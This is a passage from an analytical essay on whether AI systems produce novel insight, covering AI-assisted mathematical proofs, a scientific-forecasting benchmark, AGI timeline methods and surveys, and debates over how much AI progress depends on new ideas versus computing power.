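In Boden's terms, the proof is combinational creativity, the kind she expected computers to find hardest. It looks like Swanson's fish-oil link on a much larger scale. But Swanson joined two literatures with separate readers, while the people who invented these techniques were working on closely related problems and still did not see the connection. It would therefore be strange to say that existing knowledge had already supplied the answer. If other number theorists adopt the way the proof joins its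 parts, it will count as a novel insight even though it introduces no new concept.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's model. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified that the code proves the hypothesis as the library states it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that their checks covered both the formal statement and the proof, so this result is better verified than most of OpenAI's manuscripts were on release. The Clay institute has not yet decided whether to award its prize. In early December, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, thinks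 no human yet fully understands the proof.

Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's account, which credits both him and Claude with ideas. Alpöge writes that he had the plan to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he steered the work towards a similar situation in the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". He says Claude repeatedly surprised him, for example by proposing that a chain of mathematical transformations have a length he thinks will astonish other mathematicians.

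In a footnote to his note, he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*. It would be odd to credit him with ideas he can't yet explain. But he chose the direction, so the proof is weaker evidence about what Claude could do alone. His account is also the only one available, and he released it the day after his employer listed on the stock market.

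The proof does count against the poor-judge version, if Alpöge's description is accurate. Lean can reject a false step but can't identify which true steps lead towards the Riemann hypothesis. Near the end, Claude apparently chose those steps from an enormous number of valid ones.

Few people expected any of this so soon. Tao said in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure" the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. In October he guessed that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, but the proof came 24 years before that. Professional forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

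In March, Tao said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection. If he was right, this proof contains one of the two, but nobody can yet say which. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests a connection. Tao now places the proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. Experts will get few ideas they can rely on from a proof nobody can read, so for now the most impressive AI result in mathematics does not clearly meet the definition of a novel insight.

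### Predicting scientific advances

There is much less evidence outside mathematics. One way to look for insight in other sciences is to test whether models can predict discoveries they have not read about. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight disciplines, into a set of 17,429 questions called CUSP. They tested six models, scoring each on advances that came after its training data ended.

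GPT-5.4 was the best of the six at picking out mechanisms. Its results show the general pattern:

| Task | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the approach that will work, from four | 79.2% right | 25% by guessing |
| Propose a method that would achieve the advance | 5.04 out of 10 | No chance level |
| Say whether the advance will happen by a given date | 49.1% right | 50% by guessing |
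| Say when it will happen | 9.5 months too late on average | 0 if unbiased |

One question was whether a drug could strengthen the pain relief from opioids without also worsening their effects on breathing. Researchers published a way to do this in December 2025. GPT-5.4 predicted that this would not happen by then, chose the wrong one of four mechanisms, and gave November 2029 as the likely date.

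Taken at face value, these results support the poor-judge version. The models could pick a promising approach from a short list, but they could not tell which advances would succeed. No model got more than 52.6% of the yes-or-no questions right, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

But GPT-5.4 did almost as badly on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about, getting about 50% of the yes-or-no questions right. If a model can't answer a question about the past, its failure on a similar question about the future is not good evidence of poor foresight. The questions often depend on fine details of a result, and a model that has forgotten or never learned those details will fail either way. When Wu and colleagues let models search the web for material from before the cutoff, the models' scores improved, but a gap remained.

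The scores for proposing a method have a different weakness. A language model graded the proposals, partly on how well they matched what scientists did. GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3 out of 10 on that match, though it scored higher on feasibility. An original method that worked would also lose marks for not matching, so the low score could mean either that the model had no ideas or that its ideas differed from the scientists'. Finding out which would require testing the proposals in a laboratory.

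The six models tested on CUSP are also old by the standards of late 2026 and don't include GPT-6 Astra or any of the models used for the autumn's proofs. CUSP therefore can't show whether the systems that now do well in mathematics are any better at judging biology or physics.

### Why mathematics may not represent other fields

All the strongest results above are in mathematics, as the checkable-only version predicts. A mathematician can discard thousands of failed proofs and lose only some computing time, but other scientists usually have to test an idea in the physical world.

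Even at $1,000 each, attempting all 4,000 of OpenAI's problems would cost $4 million. Suppose a biology laboratory has 4,000 hypotheses from an equally good model, 6% of them are true, and each costs $50,000 to test. Finding all 240 true ones would cost $200 million. If the laboratory can afford only 100 tests and picks hypotheses at random, it will find about six true ones. It therefore needs a good judge of untested ideas far more than a mathematician with Lean does, but the evidence that models can do that job is thin.

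Easy checking also helps during training, because developers can reward a model for every proof that passes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, sees the Riemann proof as a sign that companies can now make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

Even in mathematics, a checker covers only part of the work. In the first round of First Proof, mathematicians gave AI systems ten problems from their own unpublished research, and the systems solved about eight. They also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", the mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The solutions were in ordinary prose, so people had to find the good ones. Litt complains that models make crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations, where a reader is likely to miss them.

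People also chose nearly all the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, whereas Erdős was equally famous for the questions he asked. Litt says that in his own research, finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. None of the 2026 results is an AI-generated conjecture or definition that mathematicians then took up, so they don't refute the checkable-only version on this point.

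The unit distance result counts against the view that AI can produce new results only where a computer can check them. The model wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the Lean version came later. So a model can produce a major result without a computer checking the final argument, at least when human experts can check it themselves. It is still unknown whether this holds in fields where experts can't settle a question by reading. AI research falls between these cases, because a computer can measure whether a new training method works, but each measurement may take weeks and a great many chips.

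## How timeline forecasts treat invention

Most methods for forecasting advanced AI were developed before AI had solved any famous open problem, and few include a number for how inventive AI will be. Invention plays no part in some forecasts. In others, the milestone being forecast requires it, the model includes it as a variable, or the forecaster uses judgement to adjust the model's result for it.

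The no-insight hypothesis concerns only the ideas of AI systems, not the new methods that human researchers may have to discover before anyone can build advanced AI. It therefore changes a forecast date only if the milestone requires inventive AI, or if the forecaster expects earlier AI systems to speed up the research leading to that milestone.

### Biological anchors

The oldest way to forecast when AI will reach human level is to compare computers with the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, predicted the late 2020s. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says these early predictions have held up surprisingly well. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all assumed that once the hardware was powerful enough, someone would work out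 the software.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined that assumption in her 2020 report on biological anchors. She asked how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, using the ideas available in 2020. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain does while growing up, and her highest was all the computation that nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She then estimated how fast better software would reduce the amount needed, and when a developer could afford it. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

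This method treats new ideas as a steady rate of improvement. Suppose that with today's ideas, training the system would take 10,000 times as much computation as the largest training run so far. If affordable computation grows fourfold a year and better software cuts the requirement to a third each year, training becomes affordable after 3.7 years. Without any improvement in software, it would take 6.6 years. The ideas that bring the date forward by about three years are all human, because Cotra's calculation gives AI no part in the research. Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, which use similar anchors, do let AI take over research tasks.

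Cotra's weights on her anchors add up to 90%. She kept the other 10% for the possibility that they are all far too low, which includes the case where no amount of computation is enough without new ideas. A reserve of this kind affects the median in a simple way. If q is the reserve and F(t) is the chance of success by year t when the method is sound, then:

P(success by year t) = (1 − q) × F(t)

With a reserve of q, the median is the year when F(t) reaches 0.5 / (1 − q). A 10% reserve puts the median at the 56th percentile of F, so it hardly moves. A 30% reserve puts it at the 71st percentile. If the reserve is more than 50%, there is no median, because the chance of success never reaches one half.

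Computing power and software efficiency have both grown faster than Cotra assumed. Sarma and colleagues report that newer data put the central estimate at around 2030. Faster growth means developers reach a given amount of computation sooner, but it is only indirect evidence about whether that amount is enough. The size of the reserve is therefore still mostly a guess.

Whether the milestone requires inventive AI depends on how one measures transformation. Sarma and colleagues mention two common measures, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth and the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work. AI without insight could automate that much work. It would have more trouble accelerating growth tenfold, because automating existing jobs raises output once, and sustained faster growth probably requires new technology.

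### METR's trend and other extrapolations

By 2025, the AI Futures Project considered benchmark results better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon and guess what task length would correspond to the milestone they care about.

METR's measurement does not require invention. Its original set of 170 tasks ran from office chores of a few seconds to programming, cybersecurity and machine-learning jobs of many hours, and a computer scored the results. METR had to time a person completing each task or estimate how long that would take, so the set contained no unsolved problems. Seven tasks were open-ended research-engineering problems, such as making a program run faster. A new trick could earn a higher score on these, but applying known tricks well would also earn a high score.

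Time horizons can miss inventiveness as well as overstate it. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in Erdős's first serious problem, which had gone unsolved for 95 years, but that does not mean Astra has a time horizon of 95 years.

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the best models precisely. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI Futures forecaster, had worried in December 2025 that METR would basically have given up by 2027, because longer tasks cost exponentially more to build and time.

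Even with a precise measurement of the current horizon, forecasters would have to choose what horizon counts as full automation of coding. Kokotajlo isn't sure whether it is one month or 100 years. From 16 hours, a working month is 3.4 doublings away and 100 working years are 13.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace, the first would take 14 months and the second about four and a half years.

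The shape of the curve matters even more. AI Futures Project expects each doubling to come faster than the last, partly because AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. This reasoning is weaker if the no-insight hypothesis is true, since people might keep an advantage on long tasks that need a new idea. When Kokotajlo ran the December model with a constant doubling time instead, full coding automation came five years later, in 2034. A lack of insight would probably cause a shorter delay than that, because even very long coding projects may need few new ideas.

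By August 2026 the forecasters had a method they liked better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's guesses are a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which means May 2028. The current uplift is uncertain. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the true value was 1.2 in August, the same formula gives May 2029.

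Their third method extrapolates revenue. In a simple version from December 2025, AI companies' annual revenue starts at about $20 billion, grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Customers mostly pay for useful work, whether or not it contains a new idea.

In August, Kokotajlo got similar dates for full coding automation from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. None of the methods measures invention, so their agreement is not evidence about whether a lack of invention would delay anything.

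### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts defined its 2047 milestone as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes proposing scientific theories, so this milestone requires AI at least as inventive as people. Sarma and colleagues at one point describe it as doing most professions as well as a typical human, but that wording comes from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom and doesn't require any discovery.

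The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts, asks them about AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These occupations include mathematics and theoretical physics, so the AI would have to do good research. It may not need much novel insight, since a scientist can be better than nine in ten colleagues without ever having an idea that other experts come to rely on.

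The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong records on short-range questions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Under the formula for Cotra's reserve, an expert with these views would not reach an overall 50% chance of AGI until the 62nd or 63rd percentile of the conditional forecast, which falls after 2050.

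The institute has also asked its experts about something closer to invention, whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it only 30%. If the Riemann proof stands and Claude deserves enough of the credit, AI solved one 14 years before that deadline. The experts' low estimates for mathematics are a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't discover, though they don't show that the experts were equally wrong about other sciences.

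Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' predictions, has two well-known AGI questions with published criteria. A "weakly general" AI must be a single system that can pass as human in a conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI" must also be a single system, and it must pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

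Neither question requires scientific work. A judge could ask for an original theory of physics, but failing to produce one wouldn't distinguish an AI from the human contestants. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weaker question and October 2032 for the stronger one. The gap has more to do with robotics and adversarial judging than with new ideas.

A forecasting platform can use only criteria that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes its dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. Novel insight is especially hard to turn into a criterion. If experts need ten years to decide whether they rely on an idea, a question about it can't be settled until ten years after the idea appears.

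| Source of median | Requires scientific work | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | No | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Yes | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Yes | 2050, if before 2100 |

The 15-year gap between 2032 and 2047 may not be due to invention, because the respondents were different people and the AI Impacts survey is three years older. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave 2060 for the same milestone, so dates can move by 13 years between surveys even when the definition stays the same. Differences in wording can also affect the dates.

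The AI Impacts survey also shows that people don't reason carefully from definitions. Its forecast for machines that beat people at every task is 2047, but its forecast for all occupations becoming "fully automatable", in AI Futures Project's summary, is 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could do every job, and slow adoption should explain little of the gap because "automatable" is about what machines could do. If respondents can put almost the same achievement 69 years apart, we can't use the difference between two surveys to infer how long they expect to wait for inventive AI.

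Two forecasts by the same person allow a better comparison. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was November 2027, and he gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The second milestone demands much more research ability, but he placed it only about a year later. However, he expects AI to accelerate its own development during that year, and someone who doubted that AI could have the necessary ideas would forecast a much longer gap.

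Differing definitions therefore explain some of the spread in forecasts, and whether a definition requires invention probably explains only part of that effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### Judgement outside the model

AI Futures Project is unusually open about what its models leave out. In a December 2025 article, it asks whether current methods lack something important, "like common sense, true original thinking, or online/continual learning" (learning on the job). There are too many such questions to model, so each forecaster weighs the arguments and relies on intuition. The timelines therefore depend on the forecasters' judgement about original thinking, although the takeoff calculations include a separate term for research taste.

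Eli Lifland made the clearest adjustment. With his inputs, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar correction to an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, while his own estimate was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

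Lifland's adjustment moved his median by about 18 months, but it moved the date by which he was 90% confident by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085. If current methods lack something fundamental, the true date would most likely fall in that late end of the forecast. But Lifland doesn't give a separate probability for a lack of original thinking, so readers can't tell how much of the adjustment accounts for it.

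Kokotajlo made no such change to his median. He is "very unimpressed" by arguments about the limits of current AI, because the last ten years have been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He takes two limits seriously, continual learning and the large amount of data AI needs to learn, but does not list original thinking. He thinks scaled-up versions of current systems could plausibly automate almost all AI research without overcoming either limit, and that new paradigms would follow soon after.

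The last step assumes much of what is in dispute. A new paradigm is a novel insight, so automated researchers would produce one soon only if they could have such insights themselves or help human researchers have them much faster. The second is reasonable, since a scientist who can test ideas ten times as fast should find a good one sooner. But the speed of progress would then still depend on how many good ideas people have.

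A lack of insight would delay full coding automation much less, because most of that work is execution. The delay would come mainly from reducing the help AI gives to research before the milestone. In its December article, AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of that help and corrected for diminishing returns to research. Together, these changes pushed its forecast for the slightly stronger coding milestone back about two years. Much of the remaining help is faster coding, which needs no insight, so removing only AI's ideas should cause less delay than removing all of its help.

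The forecasters have moved their dates earlier since then. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Lifland and colleagues gave these forecasts in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
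| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates apply if AI develops as fast as technically feasible and governments do not intervene to slow it down. The forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by 40 years on the latest. Halstead adds that the group does not track research taste as an indicator for timelines, although in early results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers.

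In November the group changed its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Lifland had lengthened his forecast to allow for unknown errors, but this error was a reason to shorten it.

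All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up, will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a system could also do the coding, so the forecast implies that coding will be fully automated by the end of 2027, two years before Lifland's August median.

The November forecast depends on invention much more than the August medians do. A company can replace its programmers with AI that has no new ideas, but it can't dismiss all its researchers unless AI also supplies new ideas. METR's estimate is weak evidence that AI can come up with them, because faster coding and more experiments could produce the same acceleration while people still decided what to try.

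### How wrong each forecast would be

If the no-insight hypothesis is true, the forecasts would err in these directions:

| Forecast | Milestone | Treatment of invention | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors, about 2050 | AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | Human ideas improve software at a steady rate, with 10% in reserve in case the anchors are far too low | Small if automating existing work is enough, too early if AI must drive sustained growth |
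| METR's trend | Software tasks of a chosen length | Absent | Small for routine coding, too early as a date for automated science |
| AI Impacts survey, 2047 | Every task better and more cheaply than people | Required by the milestone | Too early, unless respondents already expected a long wait for inventive AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2050 if before 2100 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in mainly non-physical jobs | Partly required, through research jobs | Too early, by less if good research needs few novel insights |
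| Metaculus, 2028 and 2032 | Passing a fixed set of tests | Absent | Little or none |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026, medians from 2027 to 2030 | Replacing all of an AI company's programmers | Left to judgement | Slightly too early, because AI would help research less before the milestone |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, probably 2027 | Replacing all of an AI company's researchers | Required by the milestone, with research taste as a variable | Too early, possibly by many years |

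## How far progress in AI depends on new ideas

A lack of insight in early advanced AI would slow takeoff only if AI research needs insight. The argument for a delay has three premises:

1. Getting from early advanced AI to AI far beyond human ability takes new concepts, not only more computing power and careful tuning.
2. Early advanced AI cannot supply those concepts.
3. People will therefore have to supply them, at roughly the pace they do now.

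The last premise does not follow from the other two, despite the "therefore". AI with no ideas of its own could still help people have new ideas sooner, and research may be limited by something other than a lack of ideas.

The length of the delay depends on how many insights are missing, how long people would take to find each one unaided, and how much AI speeds them up:

delay = missing insights × years per insight / speed-up

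If two insights are missing and each takes five years to find, finding them one after the other would take ten years without help. A twofold speed-up would cut that to five years, and a tenfold speed-up to only one. Searching for both at once would shorten the wait further.

### A few deep insights or many small improvements

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about AI progress on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended on a small number of deep insights. Human brains share most of their design with chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a modest change in design can apparently make an enormous difference to ability. He thought a small team with the right ideas might build an AI that improved its own design and quickly surpassed everyone else.

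Hanson thought most gains from innovation come from many small improvements, and that a few famous ideas get too much credit. He expected many organisations to build AI's abilities piece by piece, which would prevent any single project from getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky therefore expected a fast takeoff and Hanson a gradual one, but the no-insight hypothesis reverses this. If progress takes deep insights and AI can't have them, takeoff can't happen until people have them. If progress comes from thousands of small improvements, AI could make most of them without deep insight. Anyone who expects a slow takeoff because AI lacks insight must agree with Yudkowsky that progress depends on deep insights, but disagree with him that AI can have them.

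Progress in other areas of computing looks more like Hanson's description. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. In these areas, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. The algorithmic gains came mostly from incremental improvements and formed a fairly smooth curve. But a smooth curve doesn't rule out deep insights, since a new design may start out no better than the one it replaces.

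AI also seems to advance without much understanding. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI developers can train systems directly on the metrics they use to judge progress, so scores can rise long before anyone can explain why. Medical researchers can't do this because practical and ethical constraints limit their experiments on patients. Such gains in AI are a good reason to doubt that progress needs new explanations, but a weaker reason to doubt that it needs new methods, which also count as novel insights.

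### Where past efficiency gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible.

They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They varied one component at a time and measured how much computation the network needed to predict text equally well. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch to Transformers, improved it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

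Next, they trained networks of different sizes to see whether the gains depended on scale. They compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM, which reads text in order and has to compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. A Transformer can look back at the earlier text directly. At a lenient standard of performance, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at a stricter one it was 29 times as efficient. The gap between Transformers with and without the refinements made since 2017 did not widen in this way.

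Finally, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023 and added estimates from other studies. The gains multiply, so the shares below are shares of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
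| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

One change accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain, which seems to strongly support Yudkowsky. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, and that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures.

But the 2017 Transformer paper combined several techniques, and researchers had introduced the central one, attention, three years earlier for machine translation. The better balance between model size and data was barely a new concept. Developers had been following a formula based on flawed measurements, and a later team measured more carefully. AI that executes well but lacks insight should be able to make that kind of discovery.

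The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs also kept growing after its invention. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77 times at the scale of 2017 and 352 times at the scale of 2023. Developers got the larger gain by training bigger models, without another new architecture, as their computing budgets grew about fourfold a year. So even if AI progress occasionally requires a deep insight, each one may allow years of further progress.

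The same effect makes past progress hard to measure. If a company trains ever-larger Transformers of one fixed design, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% as a rate of new ideas is projecting the growth of computing power.

The exact shares are uncertain. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate to far larger models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. They did no experiments on training data, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than the one they set out to explain. Their work also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which, by another estimate they cite, were equivalent to a further tenfold increase in computation.

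### Ruthenis's case that language models will stall

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, predicts that no known way of improving language models will lead to AGI. He thinks these models have learned the solutions to a vast number of specific problems and can handle close variations, but go wrong on long problems unlike any they were trained on. He expects further training by trial and error to help only where answers are easy to check.

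He also thinks people give the models too much credit for ideas, because the person brainstorming with a model picks out the good suggestions, which is most of the work. He thinks a model left to itself chooses the obviously good idea no more often than it would by chance.

In an earlier exchange with Kokotajlo and others, Ruthenis argued that AI without novel insight wouldn't speed up research very much. An AI company's most important decisions are about which ideas to back with large amounts of computing power. Those decisions depend on how fast senior researchers think and talk to each other, on the results of major experiments, and on the quality of the untested ideas. AI without insight can deliver the results sooner, but it can't improve the ideas or do the senior researchers' thinking. Ruthenis accepted that it might double the pace of research, but not that it could increase it tenfold.

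Suppose each decision takes ten weeks, with four weeks of coding, four of running experiments and two of thought. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 weeks, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave six weeks. The result depends heavily on how the ten weeks are divided, and nobody outside the AI companies knows the real figures.

Some of Ruthenis's predictions now look wrong. He expected reports of AI making discoveries on its own to be misleading or cherry-picked, but GPT-6 Astra has since solved open Erdős problems without human help, in tests that counted its failures. He also predicted that AI would not solve mathematics, and wrote that he might have to discard his other predictions if it did. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has come much closer than he expected. In software, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often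 do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes systems completing jobs that would take people months or years, such as writing a C compiler, which Claude did almost entirely by itself.

His claim about easy checking has held up better. The strongest discoveries so far are in mathematics, where results are easy to verify, as they are in Redwood Research's software tasks. Neither the discoveries nor the software tasks show that a language model can choose a good research direction.

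The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson resumes in the comments on his essay. One reader suggests that small changes to language models might add up to AGI, much as evolution gradually produced human intelligence. Ruthenis replies that evolution can get from any organism to another through a series of viable intermediates, but engineers did not get to the aeroplane by gradually modifying carriages. Another reader mentions a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people cut the training time fifteenfold with 21 separate innovations, an average speedup of 14% each.

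Both points can be right, because performance can improve smoothly while the underlying design changes completely. The first cars were only a little better than horses, as one commenter notes, but they did not come from breeding better horses. If the no-insight hypothesis is true, AI could keep improving an old design but would not come up with a new one.

Ruthenis expects a very fast takeoff once AGI arrives. He thinks AGI is only a few insights away, that people will probably find them in 5 to 15 years, and that human extinction would follow within a year by default. The commenter who raised the point about cars objects that this would require about an eightfold acceleration, whereas the switch to Transformers less than doubled the rate of improvement. Gundlach and colleagues' results are another reason for doubt, since the Transformer's full advantage appeared only after years of growth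 in computing power.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo expects scaled-up versions of current AI systems to automate almost all AI research, and advances such as continual learning to follow soon after. He gave Ruthenis two reasons not to treat a lack of innovation as a permanent limit.

His first reason is that innovation takes long periods of independent work. A model that loses track of a task after an hour won't produce a new theory, however good its ideas are. If that is the obstacle, AI should become inventive as its time horizons lengthen, without needing a separate breakthrough.

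He also argues that an ability can improve steadily for years before anyone notices. Suppose GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at innovation, GPT-3 was three below, GPT-4 was two below and OpenAI's o1 was one below. Each model would have been better than the last, but nobody would have seen any AI innovations. The sudden arrival of AI results in mathematics in 2026 fits this account well, but it also fits Ruthenis's, because mathematics is unusually easy to check.

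Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar case in *Automating AI Research* (2026), based on the skills that AI research uses every day. He argues that AI is getting good at replicating published results, combining known techniques to solve technical problems, and optimising AI systems. These are mostly forms of execution and recombination. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, Clark writes that he is most uncertain about the distinction between engineering and invention.

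Whether Kokotajlo's "soon after" is realistic depends on what sort of advance is missing. If continual learning resembles the correction to the balance between model size and data, automated researchers could find it by running many careful experiments, without deep insight. If it resembles the Transformer, they might spend years improving systems that can't learn on the job.

### If computing power is the scarce input

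Research moves at the pace of people's ideas only if nothing else limits it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee at their company replaced by 30 digital copies, each as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour and enough extra computing power to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments and training would grow only at the usual rate.

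Most of the researchers said that the main constraint would be the time and computing power needed to run experiments. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress were far below 900:

| Researcher | Speed-up over 3 to 5 years' worth of progress | Speed-up over 10 or more years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | No estimate |
| 3 | No estimate | 20 times |
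| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 times | 5 to 10 times |

The copies in this scenario have all the originals' abilities, including insight. If 900 times as much labour of every kind speeds up progress by a factor of 20 at most, then taking away the AI's ideas can't slow progress by more than that factor, and would probably slow it by much less. On this view, takeoff is slower than many people fear mainly because experiments take computing power.

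The researchers disagreed about the role of research judgement. One thought competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as the noisy data allow. Another expected substantial speed-ups once AI matched people at setting priorities and planning research. A researcher expected a discovery on the scale of the Transformer within 3 to 10 years, or much sooner with abundant AI labour.

Five researchers are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through professional contacts. It considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, when the automation the researchers were imagining was much more hypothetical than it is now.

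When a company already has more ideas than it can test, the useful skill is telling which ones are worth testing. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft paper, the economist Tom Cunningham explains when that skill can exist. If the value of each idea is independent of all the others, past results don't help predict the value of the next one, and intelligence helps only with remembering what people have tried. If there is a hidden pattern, as in how proteins fold, AI can learn it and skip most of the tests.

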